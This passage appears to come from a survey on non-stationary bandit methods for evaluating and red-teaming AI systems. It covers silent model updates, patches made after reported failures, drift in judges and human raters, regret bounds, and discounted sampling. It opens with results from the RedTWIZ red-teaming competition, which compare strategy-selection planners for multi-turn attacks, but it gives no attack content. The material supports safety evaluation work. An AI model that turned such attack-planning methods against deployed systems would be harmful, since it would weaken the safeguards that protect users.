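RedTWIZ's competition results show how hard it is to judge a planner in a live campaign. In the first tournament, the system had four strategies and no planner, and its final success rate was 27.8%. In the second, it had seven strategies and used UCB to choose among them, and the rate rose to 34.9%, the second highest of any team. In the third, the team refined the strategies and added the planner for categories of harmful goal, but the rate fell to 12.3%.

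Neither the rise nor the fall isolates the planner's effect, because other things changed too. The second tournament introduced the planner along with the new strategies and the unscored probing phase. By the third, the defenders were more resistant, and some teams had used conversations from earlier tournaments to improve their models. When defenders patch weaknesses this way, even a good planner can look worse over time.

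The second tournament also shows that a planner can favor a weaker strategy against a single defender. UCB gave 111 of 200 conversations to a strategy that succeeded 25% of the time by the official scoring, and only 69 to one that succeeded 43% of the time. The planner's rewards came from the team's own judges, which may have disagreed with the official scorers about which attacks had worked.

A fairer test would have assigned conversations at random to UCB or round-robin within the same tournament, with the same strategies and defenders. Splitting the 1,000 scored conversations evenly would have given each rule 500, enough to detect a difference of roughly six to eight percentage points.

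## What changes while an evaluation is running

Some teams defending against RedTWIZ used conversations from earlier tournaments to improve their models, so the attacks helped change the models being tested. Other changes happen regardless of the evaluator's choices, such as when a provider updates a model, an annotator gets tired, or an airline redesigns its website. These two kinds of change affect old results differently.

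### Change with time and change with use

In *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits*, Seznec, Menard and colleagues (2020) write the average reward of arm $i$ as $\mu_i(t,n)$, where $t$ is the current time and $n$ is the number of trials the arm has already had. If only $t$ matters, the arm is *restless*. It can change while the evaluator is testing something else, so its earlier results can go stale. If only $n$ matters, the arm is *rested*, and it changes only when the evaluator tests it.

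With a reward of 1 for each recorded failure, $\mu_i$ is the recorded failure rate. Six common sources of change affect it as follows:

| Source | How the rate changes | Arms affected | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced model version | Jump at a known time | Usually many | Restless |
| Silent update under the same name | Jump at an unknown time | Usually many | Restless |
| Patch after a reported failure | Fall caused by the arm's own trials | The reported arm and related ones | Mostly rested |
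| New judge model or scoring prompt | Jump, at a known time if the evaluator made the change | All | Restless |
| Raters who tire or grow stricter | Gradual drift or steps | All that those people score | Mostly restless |
| Live websites and tools | Jumps at unknown times | Only those that use them | Restless |

There are two common ways to measure the amount of restless change. One counts the change points. The other sets a variation budget $V$, which limits the total movement:

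$$\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_i\,\big|\mu_i(t+1)-\mu_i(t)\big|\le V.$$

Only the largest change at each step counts toward the variation budget. An update that lowers one scenario's failure rate from 0.5 to 0.1 and twenty others by 0.1 each uses 0.4 of the budget at one change point. If a rater's recorded failure rates rise by 0.002 per trial for 200 trials, the drift also uses 0.4, but over 200 change points.

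### Model updates, announced and silent

An evaluator can learn from an announced update when the rates may jump, but not by how much or in which direction. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings that human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. After a large update in April, the overall quality score rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the rate of critical failures also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. The comparison uses only two batches of recordings from before the update and two from after, so something else may have caused these changes. Still, an update may not move every arm in the same direction.

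A silent update has the same mathematical form, except that nobody outside the provider knows the date. Some silent updates occur because the evaluator uses an *alias*, a name that the provider redirects to newer models, instead of a *snapshot*, a name for one fixed version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the alias deepseek-chat passed through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An evaluator who read DeepSeek's release notes could have treated those as announced changes. Using a snapshot name avoids this problem, but the provider can still alter the system prompt, filters or hardware behind it. None of the nine providers in the study gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the system described in the safety evaluation.

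An early study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), drew attention to drift, but it compared versions that were announced as different. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues looked for unannounced changes. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible first tokens of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate even when the model has not changed, partly because servers process requests in varying groups, so the researchers compared averages over neighbouring periods and flagged only large jumps.

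Researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a four-week evaluation has about a 6% chance of including a change if it covers one endpoint, and about a 48% chance if it compares ten and the changes are independent. The rate ranged from 2.2 per year at the provider Fireworks to zero on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed a change, and some changes may not have affected any verdict. One was probably a superficial change to how the service splits text into pieces.

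*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports that daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found lasting changes on eight. In one case, the host's public changelog confirmed that the host had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different model with 14 billion.

An organisation can miss changes even in its own agent. In Zhang and Esposito's data, the largest jump in quality came around the end of May, seven weeks after the last logged update. The vendor may have changed the underlying model, the firm may have made a change outside its main code, or the applicants may have been different. To estimate how long an evaluation stays useful, Zhang and Esposito model quality as a random walk, so the variance of the estimate grows from $P$ to $P+qs$ after $s$ weeks without testing. The uncertainty reaches a change of size $D$ after

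$$s=\frac{D^2-P}{q}$$

weeks. With $D$ set to the size of the April improvement, this gives about five weeks, with a 95% interval of 1 to 21. Most of the unexplained movement came in one step, however, so five weeks is only a rough guide.

### The same judge, a month later

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports a case that looks much more dramatic. A language model answered questions using one of 11 strategies, such as reasoning step by step. GPT-4o, the judge, compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline strategy, and a learning rule gave more weight to strategies that won. Liu wanted to know whether preferences learned on one kind of task, A, carried over to another, B. The *coupling* is

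$$\gamma_{A\to B}=\frac{\lVert w_{A\to B}-w_B\rVert}{\lVert w_B\rVert},$$

where $w_B$ contains the weights after training on B alone and $w_{A\to B}$ those after training on A and then B. A coupling of zero means that the earlier training left no trace.

In May 2026, coupling from text tasks to visual tasks averaged 1.18 over eight runs, with a range of 0.74 to 1.74. In June, Liu repeated the experiment with the same endpoint name, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, and got exactly zero in all eight runs. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, and Liu infers that a silent update caused it.

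That inference is weaker than it appears, because Liu reached GPT-4o through a reseller, whose service could have changed or failed instead. On 27 June, the same model name accessed through a different reseller again produced strong coupling, with averages between 0.95 and 1.25. A lasting update to the snapshot itself should have affected both routes. Liu describes the later run in one place as a replication on the official API, but says elsewhere that no official replication was attempted.

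The exact zeros are also suspicious. The learning rule picks strategies at random and adjusts their weights after both wins and losses, so two rounds of training should rarely end with identical weights. If the judge's verdicts never reached the learning rule, the weights would not change and the coupling would be zero. Liu excluded another all-zero GPT-4o result from the paper as a data artefact, and acknowledges that one documented case does not establish a general law. Whatever the cause, the endpoint name did not indicate that the results would differ.

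### Patches that follow a report

When a developer fixes a weakness because the evaluator found it, the evaluator's own trials cause the failure rate to fall. If the developer patches a scenario after five reported failures, a scenario that fails 90% of the time needs about six trials on average to trigger a patch, and one that fails 10% of the time needs 50. An algorithm that looks for failures will therefore tend to trigger patches first on the arms it favours most. The fuzzing rewards described earlier were rested even without patches, because each discovery left fewer bugs to find.

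Rested bandit models assume that an arm changes only when it is sampled, which is only partly true when developers patch failures. A fix for a failing scenario may take a week to arrive, and the evaluator may run no trials of that scenario in the meantime. The fix may also repair related scenarios that nobody has tested.

There is little direct evidence of this feedback. Chauvin and colleagues mention that providers may modify models in response to new attacks, but they did not measure any such changes. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the share of interviews with a fault in conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%, and engineers had worked on that problem. However, no code change cited an evaluation finding, and code changes were no more common in the week after reviewers submitted their findings. The study therefore cannot show that the evaluation prompted the repairs.

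Rested and restless changes are especially hard to handle together. Suppose a scheduled update may soon remove one weakness (a restless change), while another will disappear only after the evaluator has exploited it several times (a rested change). It may be best to exploit the first weakness now and save the second for later, even if the second currently produces more failures. But if the second would have lasted until the end anyway, saving it wastes trials. Seznec and colleagues prove that, with one arm of each kind, any learning strategy can lose about $T/8$ in total reward compared with a planner who knows the future, even if outcomes contain no randomness.

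### Judges and human raters

A new judge model or scoring prompt affects every arm at once, though not equally. The red-teaming formula for judge errors applies here too, except that $r$ (now the share of real failures the judge recognises) and $f$ (the share of passes it wrongly fails) can change with time. If scenario $i$ truly fails at rate $p_i$, its recorded rate is

$$\mu_i(t)=f_t+(r_t-f_t)\,p_i.$$

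Suppose an evaluator replaces a judge that has $r=0.95$ and $f=0.05$ with a stricter one that has $r=1$ and $f=0.25$. The recorded failure rates for scenarios that truly fail 10, 50 and 90% of the time rise from 14, 50 and 86% to about 33, 63 and 93%, so the safest scenario appears to deteriorate most. The ranking stays the same here because each judge's error rates are the same on every scenario, which may not be true of real judges.

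For human raters, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the many-facet Rasch model, which gives each rater a severity and warns that it can drift. With a pass-or-fail verdict and a severity that depends on time, the model becomes

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta-\delta_i-\lambda_j(t),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the rater records a pass, $\theta$ is the system's ability, $\delta_i$ the scenario's difficulty and $\lambda_j(t)$ the severity of rater $j$. If severity rises by 0.5, a pass rate of 50% falls to 38%, and one of 90% falls to about 85%.

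A change of reviewers has the clearest measured effect. In Zhang and Esposito's study, the second reviewer, who joined on 21 May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. So the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations between 9 May and 10 August, while the estimate adjusted for the change of reviewers rose by 0.48. The gap between the reviewers varied from batch to batch without a clear trend. If both had grown stricter together, the study could not have distinguished this from the agent getting worse.

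Adaptive allocation can make a change in scoring look like a difference between scenarios. If stricter scoring adds $d$ to every recorded failure rate, and a share $s_i$ of scenario $i$'s trials runs after the change, that scenario's observed failure rate rises by $s_i d$. Uniform allocation gives every scenario about the same share, so comparisons remain fair. But if an algorithm runs 80% of one scenario's trials after the change and 20% of another's, with $d=0.2$, two equally reliable scenarios would appear to differ by 12 percentage points.

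Studies have found that individual raters drift in several ways. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) measured three annotators' runs of identical labels, since longer runs may be a sign of fatigue. The average run grew from about 1.4–1.5 labels in the first batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh, and agreement fell most steeply in the later batches. Only two of the three annotators showed a consistent increase in run length.

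In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 items twice and kept their original labels on 61 and 67 of them. One annotator marked 5.6% of a group of items as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so it jumped between batches rather than drifting gradually. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes an image labeller who improved, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers selected this labeller for a distinctive pattern of drift, so the example does not show how common such patterns are.

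A rater's severity may also depend on what the algorithm has just chosen. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) lets the quality of the previous item influence how severely a rater scores the next. This influence could produce the problem that Zouhar and colleagues worried about when annotators are shown more good translations. Trials of one arm then affect the scores of another, so the change is neither purely restless nor purely rested.

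### Websites and tools

When a scenario depends on a live website or an external tool, its correct answer or difficulty can change while the model and judge stay the same. For example, if an airline redesigns its booking page, the booking scenarios may start to fail, but scenarios about baggage rules may not. In that case, $\mu_i$ jumps for the booking arms and stays constant for the rest, so the average over all scenarios may barely move. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) notes that tools, search indexes and policies change repeatedly in deployed systems, but does not measure how often.

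### Measuring the difference between versions

Abbas and colleagues propose a simple way to compare two consecutive versions of a system. The evaluator runs a fixed set of requests on both and calculates the share whose outcome differs:

$$D_{t,t+1}=\Pr\big[g_t(x)\ne g_{t+1}(x)\big],$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the outcome of request $x$ under version $t$, such as a pass or a failure. A difference may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies requests to inspect.

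If each version is run only once per scenario, random variation also counts as change. A scenario that fails with probability $p$ under both versions gives different outcomes with probability $2p(1-p)$. For scenarios with failure rates of 0, 10, 50 and 90%, an average of 21.5% of outcomes will differ between two runs of an unchanged system. If an update completely fixes the 50% scenario, the expected difference is still 21.5%, because the new version always passes that scenario and the old one fails it half the time.

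Repeated runs solve this problem. Suppose a scenario's failure rate is $p$ under the old version and $q$ under the new one. Two runs from different versions disagree with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Two runs of the old version disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, and two of the new version with probability $2q(1-q)$. Subtracting the average of the last two from the first gives

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-\big[p(1-p)+q(1-q)\big]=(p-q)^2.$$

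The measure is zero if the failure rate has not changed, and 0.25 for the repaired scenario. It requires at least two independent runs of each request on each version. An evaluator who may face a silent update must collect the repeated runs beforehand, because the old version may be unavailable by the time the change is noticed. Small changes are hard to detect because a shift of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01 to the measure, so finding one takes many requests or many more runs of each.

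## Why change breaks regret guarantees

Suppose scenario A has failed 80 of its 100 trials when the developer releases a new version that cuts its failure rate to 10%. Starting from a flat prior, the evaluator's distribution for A is Beta(81, 21), with a mean of 0.79, and the release does nothing to change it. After $m$ more trials of A, the mean will on average be

$$\frac{81+0.1m}{102+m}.$$

The estimated failure rate falls to 0.5 after 75 trials and to 0.3 after 252. By then the evaluator has run two and a half times as many trials as it took to learn the old failure rate, and the estimate is still three times the true rate.

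The same release adds to the loss by raising scenario B's failure rate to 60%, after B had failed only once in 20 trials. If Thompson sampling is choosing between these two scenarios, at first it almost never draws a higher failure rate for B than for A. Even after 252 more trials of A, it picks B only about once in 150 choices, and there is roughly a 70% chance that it hasn't tried B at all. Each trial of A instead of B finds half a failure fewer on average, so the evaluator has missed about 126 failures.

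UCB1 recovers sooner. If the results follow their averages, it returns to B after about 66 trials, because B has had few trials and so has a large uncertainty bonus. The same bonus made UCB1 too cautious for a budget of a hundred trials. That caution still causes failures whenever nothing changes, and no algorithm can avoid this trade-off entirely.

### Low regret means rarely looking back

In a stationary evaluation, an algorithm keeps its regret low by rarely trying arms that look poor. Suppose it tries one such arm ten times in 1,000 trials. The other 990 trials fall into at most 11 gaps, so at least one gap lasts 90 trials or more. If the arm becomes the best one at the start of that gap and returns to its old failure rate at the end, the evaluator gets the same verdicts as if nothing had happened, and so cannot detect the change from them.

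Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, turned this into a lower bound. Suppose that, when nothing changes, an algorithm tries a poor arm $N$ times on average in $T$ trials. Divide the evaluation into blocks short enough that a typical block contains less than one trial of that arm. Their length is on the order of $T/N$. Now raise the arm's reward above the leader's for one block and then lower it again. The algorithm will probably see nothing unusual, so it will keep choosing the old leader and lose an amount proportional to $T/N$. Those $N$ trials also contribute to the stationary regret, which is therefore at least proportional to $N$. Together these give

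$$R_{\text{change}}\;\ge\; C\,\frac{T}{R_{\text{stationary}}},$$

where $C$ depends on the arms' reward distributions but not on $T$.

For any algorithm, the product of its stationary regret and its regret on some sequence with a change is at least $CT$, where $C$ is a constant. If its stationary regret grows only as $\log T$, its regret on that sequence must grow at least as fast as $T/\log T$, which is almost linear. The larger of the two regrets is always at least $\sqrt{CT}$, so an evaluator can reduce one by accepting more of the other but cannot make both logarithmic.

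This would be true even without noise. If a single trial revealed an arm's current failure rate exactly, checking 49 poor arms would still take 49 trials. Doing so every 250 trials would use about 200 of a 1,000-trial budget, and a change could still go unnoticed for 250 trials. Checking twice as often would double the trials spent on checks and halve the possible delay. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) proves a trade-off of this kind for noiseless rewards when one arm improves. For each amount of regret that an algorithm may incur in the stationary case, it gives matching upper and lower bounds on the algorithm's worst loss after the change.

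### Measuring the loss against a moving target

Ordinary regret can hide all of this because it compares the algorithm with the best *fixed* arm. Suppose two scenarios have failure rates of 90% and 10%, and an update halfway through 1,000 trials swaps them. Testing either scenario throughout would find 500 failures on average, so an algorithm that finds 500 has zero regret, even though always testing the scenario with the higher failure rate would find 900 on average.

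*Dynamic regret* uses this second comparison. If $\mu_i(t)$ is the failure rate of arm $i$ at trial $t$ and $a_t$ is the chosen arm, then

$$D(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_i \mu_i(t)-\mathbb{E}\big[\mu_{a_t}(t)\big]\Big).$$

In the example, the algorithm that finds 500 failures has a dynamic regret of 400.

No algorithm can keep dynamic regret low if the rates may change without limit, so a useful bound has to depend on how much they change. The variation budget $V$ caps the sum, over all steps, of the largest change in any one arm's rate. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) calculates how much dynamic regret even the best algorithm incurs on the worst sequence of rates within that budget.

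Their argument divides the $T$ trials into blocks of $L$ trials each. In every block, one of the $K$ arms has a failure rate of $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and the rest have $\tfrac12$. A new random draw picks the good arm at the start of each block, so earlier results are no help. Telling two arms apart takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials, so finding the good one among $K$ takes on the order of $K/\varepsilon^2$. Setting $\varepsilon=\sqrt{K/L}$ makes the block just too short for this. The algorithm then misses the good arm for much of the block and loses on the order of $\varepsilon L=\sqrt{KL}$ failures. Over $T/L$ blocks, the total is

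$$\frac{T}{L}\sqrt{KL}=T\sqrt{\frac{K}{L}}.$$

Shorter blocks make this loss larger, but each switch uses up $\varepsilon$ of the variation budget. The blocks must therefore satisfy

$$\frac{T}{L}\sqrt{\frac{K}{L}}\le V, \qquad\text{or}\qquad L\ge K^{1/3}\Big(\frac{T}{V}\Big)^{2/3}.$$

Substituting the shortest permitted block into the total gives a loss of order

$$(KV)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

The result is close to the best possible. Rexp3, an algorithm by Besbes and colleagues that restarts at fixed intervals, matches this result up to a factor that depends on $\log K$. Wei and Srivastava remove that factor with a restarting version of UCB.

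Sometimes the evaluator can limit the number of changes but not their size. If the rates are constant within each of $N$ equal stretches, each stretch adds regret of up to order $\sqrt{KT/N}$, as in a stationary evaluation of that length, so the total is up to order $\sqrt{KNT}$. This total grows as $\sqrt T$ when $N$ is fixed, more slowly than the $T^{2/3}$ growth when the total amount of change $V$ is fixed. Regret grows faster with fixed $V$ because a longer evaluation leaves room for more changes, each smaller and harder to detect.

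### When the loss never levels off

Both formulas allow the loss per trial to shrink as the evaluation gets longer, provided that the total change stays fixed. That is a strange assumption for a team that tests continuously while the developer keeps releasing updates. If each thousand trials brings about as much change as the last, then $V=cT$ for some constant $c$, and the bound becomes

$$(KcT)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}=(Kc)^{1/3}\,T.$$

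Regret is now linear in $T$ because the hardest blocks have length $K^{1/3}c^{-2/3}$, which does not depend on $T$. However long the evaluation lasts, the algorithm gets the same small number of trials to find each new best arm, so it accumulates regret at the same rate.

Besbes and colleagues checked these growth rates by simulating Rexp3 on two arms whose success rates rose and fell in opposite directions. They ran each setting 20,000 times, with 3,000 to 40,000 trials per run. When $V$ stayed at 3, regret grew roughly as $T^{0.70}$, close to the predicted $T^{0.67}$. When $V$ grew as $T^{0.5}$, the exponent was 0.92, against a predicted 0.83. When $V$ grew as $T^{0.9}$, the exponent was 1.00, which means regret grew linearly.

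### The bounds at the size of an evaluation

With 50 scenarios, 1,000 trials and a variation budget of 5, the non-stationary formula without constants gives about 630 lost failures, while the stationary formula, $\sqrt{KT}$, gives about 224. The proven constants do not support a precise comparison, so these figures do not establish that change nearly triples the loss.

| | No change | $V=5$ |
|---|---|---|
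| Formula without constants | 224 | 630 |
| Proven minimum in the worst case | 11 | 79 |
| Proven maximum for a suitable algorithm | about 11,000 | about 11,800 |

The bottom row is no use to an evaluator, since no algorithm can lose more than 1,000 failures in 1,000 trials. For 50 scenarios and $V=5$, the proven maximum for Rexp3 drops below the number of trials only after about 1.6 million trials. The middle row is useful because it shows that, for any algorithm, some sequence of failure rates within this variation budget makes it lose at least 79 failures on average.

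The figure of 630 is not a forecast either. With these numbers, the shortest block has about 126 trials, and the proof sketch would need a gap of 0.63 between the good arm and the others, which is more than a failure rate of 0.5 can rise. The full proof caps the gap at 0.25, so in the sequence used to prove the bound, even an evaluator who never found the good arm would miss only 250 failures.

A variation budget of 5 is also large for 1,000 trials, enough to cover a dozen updates that each change some scenario's failure rate by 0.4. For one such update, the formula gives about 271, not far above the 224 for the stationary case.

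Real updates are unlikely to follow the worst sequence, in which the best arm repeatedly changes at random and its advantage is just too small to detect in time. Some changes don't affect which arm is best. If a stricter judge adds 0.2 to every scenario's recorded failure rate, the change uses 0.2 of the variation budget but adds no dynamic regret by itself.

However, the bounds describe the best possible algorithm, and an ordinary one can do much worse even when variation is small. The update in the opening example uses only about 0.7 of the variation budget, yet Thompson sampling could lose 126 failures in 252 trials. A low $V$ is therefore reassuring only if the evaluator uses an algorithm designed for change.

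Such algorithms often need to know $V$ in advance, but an evaluator waiting for a silent update does not know it. *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu, 2019) shows how much this weakens the guarantee when arms share features. For an algorithm that uses only recent results, the regret bound is proportional to $(V+1)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ if the window is set using $V$, and to $(V+1)T^{2/3}$ if it is not. At $V=5$, the second bound is 3.3 times as large as the first. Choosing the window with another bandit algorithm gives a bound of order $V^{1/4}T^{3/4}$, ignoring the number of features and logarithmic factors. This is smaller than the second bound when $V$ is large enough.

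### What the "best" model means when models change

Change causes a different problem for an evaluator who only wants to name the best model at the end. If one model leads in March and another in April, the evaluator has to decide which period counts. Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2018), in *Best of both worlds*, use the best arm in hindsight, the one that would have had the highest total reward if it had received every trial. They point out that no algorithm can predict the best arm at the *next* trial if rewards may change arbitrarily.

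Early elimination can easily discard the best arm in hindsight. Suppose a faulty tool limits one model's score to 40% for the first 200 of 1,000 trials, and the model then scores 90% for the rest, averaging 80% overall. If its rivals score 70% throughout, an algorithm that drops the weakest model after 200 trials removes the model with the highest average.

Cycling through the models in a fixed order isn't safe either. If an evaluator always runs model A in the morning and model B in the evening, and a shared service slows down every evening, B will look worse even if the two are equally good. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that an adversary can defeat any deterministic schedule by giving uninformative rewards whenever the schedule tests an arm.

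Choosing each model at random removes this weakness. Their basic method gives all $K$ arms the same probability at every trial and estimates each arm's total by inverse weighting, the correction described earlier for adaptive sampling. If $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the runner-up, averaged over the evaluation, the probability of naming the wrong arm after $n$ trials is at most

$$K\exp\!\Big(-\frac{3n\Delta^2}{28K}\Big),$$

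for any sequence of rewards fixed in advance. This guarantee is expensive. With four models and a gap of 5 percentage points, reducing the bound to 5% takes about 65,000 trials, whereas an ordinary approximation for the stationary case suggests that roughly 1,500 would do.

Inverse weighting becomes essential once the sampling probabilities vary. Suppose an adaptive algorithm runs model A mostly in a difficult period and model B mostly in an easy one:

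| | Easy period | Difficult period | Share of trials in the easy period | Raw average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 20% | 58% |
| Model B | 85% | 45% | 80% | 77% |

Model A is 5 points better in both periods but appears 19 points worse overall, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Inverse weighting corrects this on average.

### Why concentrating on the leaders stops helping

It might seem that an algorithm could be robust and still give most of its trials to the models in front. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that, against the worst sequences, it can gain no more than a constant factor in the exponent over uniform random choice. Their proof sets up two cases that differ only in the early performance of a weak arm:

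| | Reward in first half | Reward in second half | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early leader | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Weak arm, case 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.24 |
| Weak arm, case 2 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The leader wins in case 1, and the weak arm wins in case 2. To tell the cases apart, the evaluator must know whether the weak arm's early average was 0.40 or 0.44. An algorithm that spent the first half testing the leaders has too few early results from the weak arm to know this, and testing in the second half doesn't help because that half is identical in both cases. With many arms, an algorithm must neglect some of them early on, and the proof uses one of these as the weak arm.

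If the evaluation is stationary, though, uniform choice wastes trials on weak models. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues therefore looked for an algorithm that does as well as possible in both situations. Their algorithm, P1, selects models using the inverse-rank rule that Zouhar and colleagues tested on translation systems, and corrects the estimates with inverse weighting. The model in last place always keeps some chance of selection, so the algorithm can still detect a late recovery.

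P1 cannot always match the best algorithms for stationary rewards, and neither can any other robust method. Let $\Delta_k$ be the gap between the best arm and the one ranked $k$, and let $\Delta_1$ be the gap to the runner-up. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the number of trials needed in a stationary evaluation is proportional to:

- $\max_k k/\Delta_k^2$ for successive rejects, which is not robust to change;
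- $\frac{1}{\Delta_1}\max_k k/\Delta_k$ for P1, the best that any robust algorithm can guarantee;
- $K/\Delta_1^2$ for uniform random choice.

For the earlier example of four models scoring 80, 75, 65 and 50%, these come to 800 for successive rejects, 800 for P1 and 1,600 for uniform choice, so robustness requires almost no extra trials. With 100 models, one of which trails the best by 1 percentage point and the other 98 by 10, the values become 20,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. P1 then needs five times as many trials as successive rejects, but a tenth as many as uniform choice. The robust method therefore adds few trials when a team compares a handful of models, but may add many when it screens hundreds of prompts.

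### Many configurations with shared parts

An agent with eight on-off settings has 256 configurations, too many to test separately. If each setting has its own effect and each pair of settings has one interaction, 37 numbers describe all the configurations. *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits* (Xiong, Jain and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of structure, known as a linear bandit, and allows the effects to change at every trial.

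Their simplest method, G-BAI, samples configurations at random from a fixed distribution, chosen to estimate every configuration's score about equally well. The exponent in its error bound is proportional to $T\Delta^2/d$, where $d$ is the number of effects and $\Delta$ is again the average gap to the runner-up. With 37 effects instead of 256 separate arms, an evaluator would need about a seventh as many trials for the same exponent. This saving depends on single and paired effects explaining the scores at every moment.

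A second method, P1-RAGE, takes half of each sampling probability from that fixed distribution and half from an adaptive rule that favours the leading configurations. Xiong and colleagues tested both methods on simulated web pages whose design effects rose and fell over 10,000 trials. The error rates of two algorithms built for stationary rewards ranged from near 0 to 1, depending on the size and period of the swings. The methods that used the fixed distribution had much steadier error rates, and P1-RAGE was never worse than G-BAI. The stationary algorithms were also unstable in a simulation that used a week of click data from Yahoo's news page.

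*On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Non-Stationary Linear Bandits* (Maynard-Zhang, Jamieson and colleagues, 2026) found that an evaluator doesn't need to compare every pair of configurations accurately. If each configuration is plotted as a point whose coordinates are its features, the outermost points are the corners of a solid shape, and only two corners joined by an edge can be the best and second best. A configuration that beats every neighbour it shares an edge with is the best overall, so the method allocates evaluations to compare neighbours as precisely as possible.

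One method fixes the whole list of trials before the evaluation starts and runs them in random order, regardless of the results. Its error probability provably shrinks at the best possible exponential rate, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The exponents in the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 144, so the bounds leave the actual error at small budgets quite uncertain. A team that has already decided how many times to run each configuration can still shuffle the order, so that a change halfway through does not systematically favour one of them.

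### When the average is the wrong answer

These methods identify the model with the best average over the evaluation, but that average depends on how long each set of conditions happened to last. Suppose one airline agent handles ordinary days better and another handles storms better. If storms affect 5% of the evaluation but 20% of the year, the agent with the best average in the evaluation may be the wrong one to deploy. *Almost Minimax Optimal Best Arm Identification in Piecewise Stationary Linear Bandits* (Hou, Tan and Zhong, 2024) avoids this problem by weighting each set of conditions by its long-run frequency. The algorithm detects when conditions change, matches them to conditions seen earlier and estimates how often each set occurs. It must be given the number of different sets of conditions in advance, along with limits on how long each spell can last.

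Unlike weather, an old version of a model usually doesn't come back. In the successive rejects example, the developer repaired one of the four models after the first 240 of 380 trials, raising its score from 50% to 90%. Its average over the whole period is 64.7%, just below the 65% model, so in hindsight it ranks last even though it is now the best of the four. A team deciding which model to release needs each model's current score, and results from before the repair can only lower this model's estimate.

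## Discounting and discarding old results

An evaluator can guard against changes without detecting them by giving old results less weight. Discounted Thompson sampling does this gradually. Raj and Kalyani (2017), in *Taming Non-stationary Bandits*, shrink every arm's counts by a factor $\gamma$ at each trial, then add the new result to the arm that produced it. If $S_i$ and $F_i$ are the discounted numbers of failures and passes for scenario $i$, the update is

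$$S_i\leftarrow\gamma S_i+x_i,\qquad F_i\leftarrow\gamma F_i+y_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if scenario $i$ has just failed, $y_i$ is 1 if it has just passed, and both are 0 if the trial was of another scenario. The algorithm then draws from Beta$(S_i+1,\,F_i+1)$ as usual. While a scenario goes untested, its mean stays roughly the same but its distribution widens, which gives it a better chance of a high draw.

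With $\gamma=0.95$, a result has 95% of its original weight after one more trial and 36% after 20. All the weights together add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20 trials. This greatly speeds up recovery in the earlier example, where scenario A had failed 80 of 100 trials before a release cut its failure rate to 10%. If the evaluator has discounted from the start, the mean after $m$ more trials of A is on average about

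$$\frac{3+14\times0.95^m}{22}.$$

It falls below 0.3 after 27 trials, instead of about 252 without discounting. If the evaluator starts discounting only at the release, the drop takes about 53 trials because the old record still has its full weight of 100 at that point.

Scenario B recovers too. It had failed once in 20 trials, and after 27 trials of A, those 20 results count as five at most. Thompson sampling then picks B at least about one time in five, whereas without discounting it picked B about one time in 150 even after 252 trials.

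A sliding window drops old results completely. *Sliding-Window Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Settings* (Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò, 2024) analyses a form of Thompson sampling that counts only the last $\tau$ trials across all arms and draws each arm's failure rate from Beta$(1+\text{failures},\,1+\text{passes})$. With a window of 20, the estimate for A is below 0.3 by 15 trials after the version change, and after 20 trials no result from the old version remains.

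### Twenty trials shared among fifty scenarios

A memory of 20 trials is enough for two scenarios, but 50 scenarios would have an average of only 0.4 trials each. A scenario that always fails would then have a mean estimated failure rate of about 0.58, and one that never fails would have a mean of about 0.42.

With such a short memory, the algorithm can barely concentrate on bad scenarios. Suppose one scenario has 16 failures and 4 passes in memory, while the results for the other 49 have faded completely. Thompson sampling then draws a failure rate anywhere between 0 and 1 for each of the 49, and at least one of these draws is nearly always higher than the draw for the known bad scenario. It would choose the known bad scenario about once in 600 trials, compared with once in 50 under uniform allocation.

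A longer memory solves this problem but makes the estimates slow to adjust again. Remembering ten trials for each of 50 scenarios requires a total memory of 500 trials, or $\gamma=0.998$. The estimate for A then takes about 189 trials to fall below 0.3, which is not much better than 252.

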